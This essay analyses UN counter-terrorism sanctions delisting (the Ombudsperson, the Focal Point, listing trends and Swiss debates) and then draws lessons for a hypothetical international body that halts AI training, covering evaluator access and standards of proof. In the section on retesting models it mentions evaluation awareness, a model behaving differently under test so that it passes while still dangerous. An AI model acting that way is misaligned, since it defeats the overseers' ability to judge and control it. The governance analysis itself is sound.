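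The new procedure starts only when someone takes up the post, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*. People on the other lists have therefore gained nothing from resolution 2744 so far, unless the Secretary-General has filled the post with little publicity since the Swiss statement.

An appointment became more difficult in 2026, when a dispute over Iran left the Council's sanctions committees and working groups without chairs. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Britain, France and the United States consider the UN sanctions on Iran back in force, while China and Russia maintain that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. China and Russia would not accept a list of chairs that included the Iran committee, which the other three insisted on including. The dispute was still unresolved in August, according to The National's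 *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

Each month's Council president took over the most urgent work, and some members apparently wanted to keep that work to a minimum to maintain pressure for an agreement. The same dispute presumably affected the working group that must be consulted about the Focal Point. The 1267 committee had no chair either, so the dispute could also affect the Ombudsperson's office.

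### Extending the Ombudsperson to every list

The proposal to give everyone under UN sanctions access to an Ombudsperson predates the enlarged Focal Point. In 2018 James Cockayne, Rebecca Brubaker and Nadeshda Jayakody of the UN University published *Fairly Clear Risks*, a study of fairness in UN sanctions. According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the study found that between 2010 and 2017 more people without access to the Ombudsperson went to court over their UN listings.

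The later appendix lists only four such judgments from those years, one in 2016 and three in 2017. The 2018 study may have counted more widely, perhaps by including unfinished cases. Otherwise it described the very beginning of a trend, and most of the later judgments came from the Iranian cases that may not belong in the count.

*Fairly Clear Risks* recommended review procedures designed for each kind of sanctions, with separate arrangements for armed conflicts and for the spread of nuclear and other weapons, rather than simply a larger Ombudsperson's office. Biersteker, van den Herik and Brubaker developed the idea in 2021, using the Congo as an example. When Council members discussed it informally in April 2022, some worried that it would create two classes of review. Most members preferred to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list.

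In October 2022 the Council created sanctions for Haiti and said in the resolution's preamble that it intended to consider letting people on the new list petition the Ombudsperson. When it renewed the sanctions a year later, it referred to the Focal Point instead. Some permanent members opposed a wider mandate for the Ombudsperson, and the Council adopted resolution 2744 as a compromise.

The best argument for extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to other lists is that the sanctions are much the same on every list, but the review available to a person depends on which list they are on. Biersteker and van den Herik see no clear reason for this difference. A Libyan whose assets the UN froze by mistake suffers as much as a Tunisian in the same position, but only the Tunisian can have an independent person examine the case.

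Supporters also argue that fair procedures help sanctions work. Switzerland and its partners warned that governments might be legally unable to apply UN sanctions fully as long as their courts found the procedures inadequate. The Qadhafi case shows that courts are willing to intervene. But extending the Ombudsperson's mandate would not necessarily stop them, since the EU's highest court insisted on its own review in 2013 even though the Ombudsperson already existed.

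The weaker procedure, the Focal Point, could also become the normal one. It covers 14 sanctions programmes, while the Ombudsperson covers one. Biersteker and van den Herik fear that governments will come to see the Ombudsperson as an exception and reduce the office to the Focal Point's level, or that the model will disappear if the Council ever ends the 1267 sanctions. This is speculative, but the Council has already taken away access to the Ombudsperson for those on the Taliban list.

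The main argument against extending the Ombudsperson's role to other sanctions lists is that sanctions in a civil war are often part of a negotiation. A UN envoy might offer to lift a militia leader's travel ban if his fighters observe a ceasefire. If an Ombudsperson then had him removed from the list because the evidence was weak, the envoy could no longer bargain with that offer. Avoiding such conflicts was one reason the Council originally limited the office to the 1267 list. The Council is also reluctant to define exactly what a person must do to get off the other lists, which leaves a reviewer without clear criteria to apply.

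This is a good reason to be careful with militia leaders, but not to deny everyone a recommendation. A man listed through mistaken identity is no use in a negotiation. The Council could let the reviewer decide whether the claims behind a listing are true, and let diplomats decide when a real militia leader has done enough. It would keep its power to vote on disputed removals.

An Ombudsperson who reviewed an Iran listing would face a more practical difficulty, because the report would have to go to a committee that China and Russia do not recognise. No delisting procedure can settle whether the sanctions still exist. China and Russia might reject the report because they think the listing has already ended, while the other members might refuse to treat the name as removed on those grounds.

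Biersteker and van den Herik suggest that the new Focal Point could write reports that imply a recommendation to an impartial reader. This might help a petitioner whose case is obvious. But governments refused to let the Focal Point recommend removal openly, and they could object to an implied recommendation just as easily. It would also leave the voting rule unchanged.

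## How governments carried out the sanctions before and after 2009

Lawsuits involved only a few dozen of the people on the 1267 list. Government conduct is a broader test of whether the sanctions worked, because governments have to freeze assets, enforce travel bans and propose new names. In 2009 many diplomats feared that European governments would stop doing this unless the procedure became fairer. No government is known to have stopped for that reason, either before the Ombudsperson started work or since. New listings have almost stopped, but the steepest recent fall came years after the reform.

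### Warnings before the reform

The Monitoring Team reported several times between 2007 and 2009 that doubts about fairness were harming the sanctions. David Cortright collected these warnings in his December 2009 paper for the Fourth Freedom Forum. In November 2007 the team wrote that implementation suffered because some states "question the fairness of its application". It added that governments often cited legal reasons for not proposing names, especially when they feared a court challenge. In May 2009 the team reported that some states were disregarding the sanctions because they thought them ineffective, and that some questioned their legitimacy.

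By October 2009 the United Nations' Monitoring Team was warning that legal and political challenges could undermine the Security Council's authority to impose sanctions. Its *Tenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2009) included an annex on litigation by people on the list. The Committee's Austrian chair, Thomas Mayr-Harting, told the Council about growing criticism from governments and about thirty court cases, according to Security Council Report's *December 2009 Monthly Forecast* (2009). The second Watson report found that more than 50 governments had expressed concern about due process.

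Cortright quotes criticism of the procedure, but none of the passages he quotes mentions a state that had released a listed person's money in protest. Some UN officials told him that the lawsuits were a good sign, since nobody would pay lawyers to fight sanctions that had no effect.

Enforcement was nevertheless poor. In reports covering the first two years of the travel ban, states did not mention stopping any listed person at a border. The few stops reported later all turned out to be cases of mistaken identity. One Swedish citizen travelled freely around Europe while on the list.

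The amount of money that states reported frozen fell from $93.4 million in January 2006 to $85 million in November 2007. This does not necessarily mean that governments had become less willing to freeze money, because one state had discovered that some of it did not belong to a listed person, and the Afghan government had recovered some Taliban assets. Many governments reported late or not at all, and in its *May 2009 Monthly Forecast* (2009), Security Council Report expected this to hinder the Committee's review of the list.

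### Fewer new names

Cortright used the number of new listings as a rough measure of governments' commitment. His figures cover both Al-Qaida and the Taliban:

| Year | Names added |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 7 |
| 2001 | 267 |
| 2002 | 53 |
| 2003 | 77 |
| 2004 | 44 |
| 2005 | 32 |
| 2006 | 24 |
| 2007 | 8 |
| 2008 | 32 |
| 2009, to 13 December | 7 |

The total for 2001 includes 142 Taliban members, most of whom the Committee listed before the attacks of 11 September. One Philippine organisation, the Rajah Solaiman Movement, accounted for nine of the 32 names in 2008 and much of the rise that year.

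Most of the decline in new listings came before the *Kadi* judgment of September 2008. Only eight names were added in 2007, and seven in 2009, when fear of the courts could have been a factor. Cortright suggested that the early listings had already covered the most important targets. Police and soldiers had also captured or killed many members of Al-Qaida, and its attacks on Muslim civilians had made recruitment harder.

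He then compared the list with the UN's newer lists for Iran and North Korea. The Iran list grew from zero to 75 names between 2006 and 2008, and the Committee for North Korea added 13 in 2009. People on those lists had no better way to challenge their listing than people on the 1267 list. Governments were evidently willing to use a flawed procedure when they considered the threat urgent. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easier to show that a company makes missile parts than that a man supports a terrorist cell. But it counts against the idea that unfair procedures alone had deterred governments.

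### Europe restores the freezes

After the *Kadi* judgment, the European Commission reimposed the freeze on Yassin Kadi and Al Barakaat in November 2008, before the old one lapsed. Neither therefore had a chance to move any money, although the American counter-terrorism expert Jonathan Winer called the judgment a "devastating blow" to financial sanctions against terrorist groups.

The EU also changed its procedure so that it could keep applying the UN list. The Council of the European Union (2009) stated in its text for the amended regulation that the new rules fully respected the binding force of Security Council resolutions. Listed people would get reasons and a chance to reply, but the EU still intended to freeze the assets of everyone the Committee named. EU court rulings had made the sanctions harder to apply, but they had not persuaded European governments to stop.

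Britain responded even faster to its defeat in *Ahmed*. The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its judgment of 27 January 2010, but the court refused on 4 February. Six days later, the Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010 became law. It treated the Terrorism Order and its predecessors as valid, which kept the freezes in place until the end of the year. A permanent Act in December required the Treasury to have a reasonable belief, rather than a suspicion, before it imposed a lasting freeze, and gave people a right of appeal to a court.

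The emergency law restored freezes only on people whom Britain had chosen itself, so it is limited evidence about the 1267 list. It does show that when a court strikes down an asset freeze for lack of proper authority, a government is likely to ask the legislature for that authority. British ministers asked Parliament and got it within two weeks.

### The Swiss threat

Switzerland came closest to an open refusal. In September 2009 the upper house of its parliament unanimously passed a motion by Dick Marty, a senator who had investigated secret CIA prisons for the Council of Europe. The motion told the government to inform the Security Council that Switzerland would stop applying counter-terrorism sanctions to individuals who had been denied basic legal protections. The government opposed the motion. Swissinfo's *UN terrorism blacklists targeted by Senate* (2009) reported that the foreign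 minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, said Switzerland would abide by the Security Council's decisions, although she accepted that the lists could cause problems for individuals.

The lower house approved the motion on 4 March 2010 by 79 votes to 31. By then the Security Council had created the Ombudsperson. Marty hoped the vote would start discussions in other countries and at the UN, according to the Charity & Security Network, an American group that follows how counter-terrorism rules affect charities.

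Switzerland kept updating its sanctions list. On 23 March 2010, less than three weeks after the vote, the government added two names and deleted five to match changes at the UN, according to VQF's *Newsletter 128*, a notice to Swiss financial firms.

Ammann, Flückiger and Schnyder (2025) report in *Non-application des sanctions de l'ONU* that Parliament neither enforced nor dropped the motion. Since 2013, both houses have repeatedly extended the deadline for dealing with it, most recently in September 2024. One senator explained in 2020 that keeping the motion pending gave the government a regular occasion to report on its efforts to make UN sanctions fairer.

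Swiss politicians gave the Ombudsperson some of the credit for the improvement. In 2019 Filippo Lombardi, speaking for the upper house's foreign affairs committee, described the office as one of the motion's successes. This overstates the motion's influence, since Denmark had proposed an ombudsperson four years before Marty's motion and the second Swiss vote came after the Security Council had acted.

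A year later, the same committee gave a different reason for thinking the motion had largely achieved its purpose. The European Court of Human Rights had held in *Al-Dulimi* that Swiss courts must be able to check a UN listing for arbitrariness. In 2021 the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, told senators that Switzerland's highest court had confirmed this right. The motion had objected that Switzerland was suspending people's rights without letting them appeal, and Swiss judges could now hear such appeals.

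In 2020, Cassis still considered the Ombudsperson's powers and institutional position inadequate. When he asked parliament to drop the motion in 2022, the upper house refused by 21 votes to 16 and the lower house by 126 to 64. A majority of the lower house's foreign affairs committee thought that UN procedures still fell short on human rights, despite the Ombudsperson's successful work.

The government moved in the opposite direction from the motion in March 2016, three months before *Al-Dulimi*, when it adopted an ordinance that makes every change to the UN's lists take effect automatically in Switzerland. A Swiss government notice of 27 March 2026 confirmed that the Committee's latest changes had entered into force without delay. Switzerland applies the Security Council's listings as soon as they appear, although it has become one of the Council's most persistent critics on due process.

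### New listings since 2009

If governments had been proposing fewer names because of doubts about fairness, they should have proposed more once there was an Ombudsperson. The list's reference numbers can be used to estimate whether they did, because each person listed for ties to Al-Qaida or ISIL has a permanent number, and the numbers appear to follow the order of listing.

Cortright's figures show that the Committee had added 273 such people by December 2009. Ahmed al-Sharaa, now Syria's president, was number 317 when the Committee listed him in July 2013. Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani group Jaish-i-Mohammed, became number 422 in May 2019. An Iraqi added on 26 March 2026 is number 438, according to the United Nations. The differences give a rough rate for each period:

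| Period | People added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2006 | 228 | 38 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 45 | 15 |
| December 2009 to July 2013 | about 44 | 12 |
| July 2013 to May 2019 | about 105 | 18 |
| May 2019 to March 2026 | about 16 | 2 |

These figures leave out organisations and are too coarse to show what happened immediately after the Council strengthened the Ombudsperson in June 2011. But they show no recovery in the office's first three and a half years. The pace picked up when ISIL was seizing territory in Iraq and Syria and attracting foreign fighters, then collapsed after 2019. A lack of independent review cannot explain the collapse, because the Ombudsperson was available throughout.

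The list is nearly the same size as it was in 2010. Michaelsen (2010), in *The Security Council's Al Qaeda and Taliban Sanctions Regime*, counted 256 individuals and 108 entities linked to Al-Qaida in January of that year. In late 2025 there were 252 individuals and 89 entities. About 160 people were added in between, and roughly as many were removed.

### France's complaint and the additions of 2026

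At a Security Council meeting on 4 February 2026, France pointed out that the Committee had made only one new designation in three years. Denmark, which chaired the Committee in 2025, warned that a list without the current terrorist leaders could lose its effect, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026).

The Monitoring Team had the same concern. Its thirty-seventh report, circulated with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), called the list "relatively static" and recorded one new listing in 2025. The report marks which of the people it mentions are on the list, and many of the most important are not. The list does not include Saad al-Awlaki, the leader of Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen, or Abdul Qadir Mumin, a Somali commander whom some governments believe to be the overall head of ISIL. ISIL's deputy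 leader, known as Abu Khadija, died in March 2025 without ever being listed.

Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, a senior ISIL figure in West Africa, was also not on the list at the end of 2025. Nigerian and American forces killed him in May 2026. According to Security Council Report, he was ISIL's deputy leader by then.

In March 2026 the Committee added two Iraqis with alleged roles in ISIL's finances, including Abd el Hamid al-Khatouni, who had served as the group's financial management officer. Asset freezes were designed for targets like financiers. The dispute over Iran had left the Committee without a chair, but governments could still agree on a listing when they wanted to, though two names hardly make up for the previous three years.

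The Monitoring Team's chapter on implementation does not mention court challenges or complaints about fairness, which took up much space in its reports from 2007 to 2009. The omission could reflect a real improvement, but it is hard to tell whether governments have stopped complaining or the team has stopped recording their complaints. The chapter is barely two pages long, mostly about weapons, and gives no total for frozen assets or count of people stopped at borders.

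Before al-Sharaa, Syria's new leader, came off the list in November 2025, the Committee received six requests to exempt him from the travel ban and granted them all. This is one modest sign that governments respect the rules, since those that wanted to meet him asked permission instead of ignoring the ban.

### Separating the causes

Weak implementation had at least four causes, and the Ombudsperson could do something about only one of them.

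Doubts about fairness mattered most in Europe. Cortright accepted that these doubts made some governments reluctant to propose names, but concluded that they were not the main reason for poor compliance. He also suspected that some governments used due process as an excuse for doing nothing. Later events support his conclusion, because listings eventually fell to their lowest level even as the procedure became fairer.

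Other countries lacked the capacity to carry out the sanctions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assessed 18 countries in 2004 and 2005 and found that all of them had weaknesses in freezing and confiscating terrorist assets. Some governments had no legal power to freeze money, and some struggled even to send the list to all their own officials. Fairer hearings in New York would not fix these problems.

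Poor entries made this worse. In 2008 the list included at least 16 dead people and probably another 15, and many entries had no passport number or other details to distinguish the person from others with the same name. One European banker accused the UN of "polluting the sanctions environment" with names that banks could not identify. The Committee was slow to respond. According to Michaelsen, in March 2007 it received 115 names whose entries nobody had updated for at least four years, but its review changed none of them. The later improvement came mainly from the full review of the list that the Council ordered in 2008 and the regular reviews required by resolution 1904, which also created the Ombudsperson.

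Council politics can block a listing however good the evidence is. The Committee works by consensus, so a name tends to get through only when no member has a reason to protect the person or distrust the government that proposed the listing. The Taliban entries barely changed between 2001 and 2009. The Committee added only one Taliban member, despite a growing war in Afghanistan, and 12 men who had made peace with the Afghan government remained under sanctions.

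In a recent case, politics was hard to separate from disagreement about evidence. China and Pakistan asked the Committee to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that attacks Pakistani forces and Chinese projects in Pakistan. Britain, France and the United States put the request on hold, reportedly because they saw too little evidence of a link to ISIL or Al-Qaida. Some governments told the Monitoring Team that the group shared training camps with ISIL's Afghan branch, while others denied any association. The three countries that placed the hold may have been applying the listing criteria properly, or they may have had little wish to help China, or both.

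Pakistan has raised a different complaint about fairness, that UN sanctions "have singled out adherents of one religion, namely Muslims". It wants the sanctions to cover far-right extremists too. China has accused other states of double standards. The Ombudsperson cannot address these objections, because the office reviews whether a listed person belongs on the list and has no say over whom governments leave off it.

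Changes in the threat have also made asset freezes less useful. Cortright noted in 2009 that terrorist cells were moving from banks towards cash and informal money transfers. Today JNIM, Al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel, taxes gold mines and charges road tolls. The Monitoring Team reported that JNIM also received a ransom of about $50 million for a kidnapped member of a Gulf royal family. A government might reasonably doubt that listing another JNIM commander would do the group much harm.

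Al-Qaida's decline could explain the shortage of new names in 2009, but not in 2025, when the Monitoring Team described an intensifying threat in West Africa, the Sahel and South Asia. Many leaders were available to list, so the recent shortage probably has more to do with Council politics and doubts about how useful listing is.

### How much the Ombudsperson changed

Enforcement of the sanctions had suffered less than the warnings of 2009 suggested. European governments were still freezing the assets of people on the list when the Ombudsperson took office, and they had rewritten their laws to keep doing so. At most, the office prevented a breakdown that many diplomats feared.

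The Ombudsperson's office probably helped make the sanctions easier to defend in Europe. Ministers could tell their parliaments and courts that the UN now had an independent reviewer, and the Swiss debates show them doing so. But the office shares the credit with the EU's new procedures and the right to go to a national court, which addressed the same complaint. In Switzerland, politicians eventually treated the court ruling as the more important remedy. There is little sign that the office made governments enforce the sanctions better or propose more names.

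The number of listings might even understate its effect. If Kimberly Prost was right that the chance of a later petition had made governments more careful, some names are missing because governments decided not to submit weak cases, which would be a success. But governments could equally have held back strong cases because they did not want to expose them to an outsider.

Telling these apart would require knowing which states proposed names each year, which proposals they dropped and why, and which ones other members blocked. Designating states can keep their identity secret, and the Committee does not publish a record of its holds and objections. Yearly totals of money frozen and travellers stopped, by country, would show whether enforcement improved after 2009. The Monitoring Team struggled to collect those figures before the Ombudsperson existed, because many governments did not believe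 they had to report them.

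## What an international body that halts AI training could copy

No international body can order a company or government to stop an AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If states created one (a halt body), it would often have to act on evidence it could not publish, as the Committee does. Proof that a model is dangerous might come from an informant inside a company, or from technical results that would help others build it.

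The Ombudsperson's record since 2010 suggests which procedures a body that halts AI training could copy. Nobody has tried these procedures on AI, so any judgment about what to copy is an inference from the UN's experience, and it is weakest where a training run differs most from a person on a sanctions list.

### Proposals for a halt

One early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Two years later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, published a detailed proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, described a coalition led by the United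 States and China. It would sort training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues set the upper limit on training compute low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that limit, so the ban would cover training at a scale companies had already reached by 2025. Inspectors could enforce the limit without deciding whether a model was dangerous.

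A fixed limit on training computation becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. They would therefore also restrict research into better methods.

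Secret evidence would matter most for finding violators. The coalition would use intelligence agencies, supply-chain records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to look for hidden AI chips. It would also interview researchers to find out whether they were doing forbidden work. The United States and China would each be free to use its own intelligence to check the other.

An Executive Council, initially made up of just those two countries, would govern the agreement. The proposal's main text, which summarises longer draft articles, does not describe how an accused company or state could see the intelligence against it or appeal. Coalition members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the work, so a false report could start a confrontation between governments.

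The proposal is more specific about when the restrictions on everyone might end. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. These conditions would not help a company quickly show that an informant had lied.

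Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### How AI companies handle secret evidence now

Outside evaluators already examine secret evidence about AI, but only with the companies' permission. Staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to investigate how much AI had accelerated the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

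Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the subjects it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. However, it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing the confidential information.

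The missing evidence concerned a figure close to one of Anthropic's own safety thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says Anthropic would reach the threshold if it observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI was plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

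In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

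The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in much the same way as a narrative summary and a statement of case. The sentence in the public version matched the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both versions could point out the omission, which is a strong argument for giving an outsider access to evidence the public cannot see.

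Anthropic's current terms for independent evaluators are among the more generous. In October 2026, the company announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators*. It wanted evaluators to examine information that could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, and then publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company could not veto those conclusions. It could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

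OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced narrower arrangements with four organisations in November. Two of them published their terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The main differences from the Ombudsperson's position are these:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI | The Ombudsperson |
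|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and records | Whatever each government agrees to share |
| Secrets in the report | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions | The government that supplied a secret can keep it out |
| What the public gets | A report that discloses whether redactions mattered | Reports that can explain how redactions affected the conclusions | Announcements of removals and running totals, but no reports on petitions |

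OpenAI added some restrictions that could hide important results. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

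These terms still improve on those of June 2026, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Voluntary access can also shrink after work has begun. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed its project, which might prevent a definitive finding. METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted the US Congress to obtain the full METR report by subpoena, a legal order that a company cannot simply decline.

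### How a halt differs from a listing

Most petitioners to the Ombudsperson lack the support of a powerful government. Scher and colleagues expect most advanced AI development to remain in the United States and China, so the target of a halt would often be a company that one of those governments valued, or the government itself. Other countries can freeze a listed person's bank accounts without his own government's help. To stop a training run, they would need its home government to enforce the order, or would have to cut off the supply of chips, which would work only if the company did not already have enough.

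The target of a training halt would also hold most of the evidence. A shopkeeper accused of financing terrorism may have an invoice, but the designating state has the informant and the intercepted phone call. An AI developer has the model, the training records and the engineers, and the accusing state may have seen little of what they could reveal.

Disclosing intelligence about a terrorist mainly endangers the people and methods that produced it. Disclosing evidence about a dangerous AI system can do harm even if its source is already public, because a description of how the developer achieved the result might help others repeat it. Members of the halt body would be among the most likely to try. Sending them a full report, as the Ombudsperson does with the Committee, could spread the capability that the halt was meant to contain.

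Despite these difficulties, a halt body would have an advantage over the Ombudsperson, because it could test some accusations directly. If a developer saved its model, an independent team can check whether it does what the accuser claims. The Ombudsperson has no similar way to find out who attended a meeting in Sarajevo in the 1990s.

Mistakes in either direction would also do more harm. An unjustified listing can ruin a person's life, while an unjustified halt could stop the work of thousands of people and let rivals overtake a company. The Committee can relist someone the Ombudsperson wrongly clears, and other counter-terrorism measures still apply, but a model from a wrongly cleared training run might spread or cause large-scale harm before anyone could stop it.

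### The reviewer and the files

An international body that halts AI training should copy the Ombudsperson's independent review. The office's main achievement was to let someone other than the accuser examine the accusation. In Saad al-Faqih's case, Kimberly Prost showed that a reviewer can support a petitioner even when most committee members want to keep him on the sanctions list.

The Ombudsperson works on an insecure consultancy contract without a deputy, and the post has been vacant for long periods. A body that halts AI training should not copy these weaknesses, because a company worth billions and its government would have far more reason to put pressure on the reviewer than most states on the 1267 Committee have. A single fixed term, a budget settled in advance and a deputy ready to take over would reduce the risk.

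The reviewer would also need a technical team, and finding one without ties to the companies would be hard. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A halt body could make all three measures compulsory.

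The Ombudsperson's access agreements need more adaptation. The office negotiated them one at a time and still has none with Russia or China. A body that halts AI training could not wait until an alarming report arrived to start negotiating with China or the United States. Its founding agreement would have to require members to give the reviewer access to relevant intelligence, computing sites, saved models and training records, and set the terms of that access.

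Governments would probably resist an absolute duty to open their intelligence files. The UN record suggests that, as a fallback, an accusation should carry little weight if the government making it will not explain it. But a body that halts AI training would also need a similar rule for developers. If a developer refused to let the reviewer test a saved model, the halt should continue. Otherwise, a company with a dangerous model could get the halt lifted by withholding the best evidence.

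The body could also be more open than the UN by copying a practice from AI evaluation. The reviewer should be free to disclose that someone withheld evidence and how this affected the conclusion. Governments and the public could then tell a well-supported finding from one that depended on trust.

### Fresh review by testing the model again

A body that halts AI training should copy the Ombudsperson's practice of judging a case on current facts, and should rely mainly on new tests to establish them. If the reviewer can independently confirm an accusation this way, its source matters much less, and the developer can challenge the tests without learning who reported the model.

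Testing would leave some cases unresolved. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated its data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists another problem, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave differently under test and pass while still being dangerous.

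A training run is also unfinished when the halt takes effect. The reviewer can test the latest saved version, called a checkpoint, but the developer plans to make it more capable, and a safe result now would not show that the later version will be safe. The reviewer would have to forecast what further training would produce, and even the people with the best information may disagree about that. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

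A UN petitioner's old conduct usually counts for less as the years pass, but a saved AI model keeps its abilities, and better methods may let the developer get more out of it later. A body that halts AI training should therefore reopen a case when the facts change, but should not count the passage of time alone in the developer's favor.

### How strong the evidence must be

The "reasonable and credible basis" test is a good starting point because it accepts intelligence as evidence but rejects unsupported assertions. However, it leaves unclear how likely the accusation must be to be true, and the Anthropic figures show how much that could matter.

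Suppose a treaty had required a halt when AI doubled a company's pace of progress. METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A reviewer applying the Ombudsperson's test could reasonably have found a basis for a halt. The case would have been close on the balance of probabilities and would have failed under the criminal standard. The company and its accusers could have agreed on every number and still disagreed about the result because they applied different standards of proof.

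The required probability should depend on how long the halt will last. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *H* the harm from letting a dangerous run continue, *c* the monthly cost of stopping a harmless one, and *T* the number of months needed to settle the question. A temporary halt is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the expected cost of a mistake:

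*pH* > (1 − *p*)*cT*, which means *p* > *cT* / (*cT* + *H*)

If the harm were 50 times the monthly cost, a one-month halt would be justified at a probability of about 2%, a three-month halt at 6% and a one-year halt at 19%. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that testing will settle the question by the end of the halt. The formula still shows why a lower standard makes sense for a short halt than for a long one.

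If used alone, the formula would justify stopping everyone for years over even a tiny probability of global catastrophe, and a government could halt a rival by inventing a frightening story. The reviewer should therefore always require specific information that someone can check, even for a halt of a few weeks. To extend the halt, the body should require proof on the balance of probabilities, the standard Ben Emmerson proposed for the Ombudsperson, unless the developer has obstructed the tests.

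### Dialogue and deadlines

Like the Committee, a body that halts AI training would have to act without warning, since a developer with a week's notice could copy the model to another site or rush to finish it. But the body should tell the developer what it suspects as soon as the training run has stopped.

The Ombudsperson's dialogue with petitioners is worth copying. Petitioners sometimes gave Prost documents that no government had, and engineers could often explain a strange test result within hours. The reviewer should tell the engineers which capability the body is worried about and the planned test for it, but not necessarily who reported the capability. To protect an informant who knew about one checkpoint, the reviewer could ask for every checkpoint.

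The body should also copy the UN's use of fixed time limits, but make them shorter. Recent petitions to the Ombudsperson took about 14 months. In that time, a rival improving at METR's estimate of Anthropic's current pace would make as much progress as Anthropic used to make in 28 months. Few governments would accept their leading company being halted for that long over an untested accusation.

A serious technical review still takes weeks. METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Transluce has six weeks for its pilot at OpenAI, and Apollo planned four months with a team of six. A body that halts training might, with good access, aim to give a first answer within two weeks and a full one within three months. It would need money for travel and translation from the start, since shortages of both have delayed the Ombudsperson.

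The body also needs a rule for whether a halt continues after a missed deadline. The least bad rule is probably that the halt continues if the developer caused the delay and ends if the accusing state did, so that the developer can't end a halt by stalling and the accusing state can't prolong one that way. If neither is at fault, the reviewer could grant one short extension.

### One accusation, three findings

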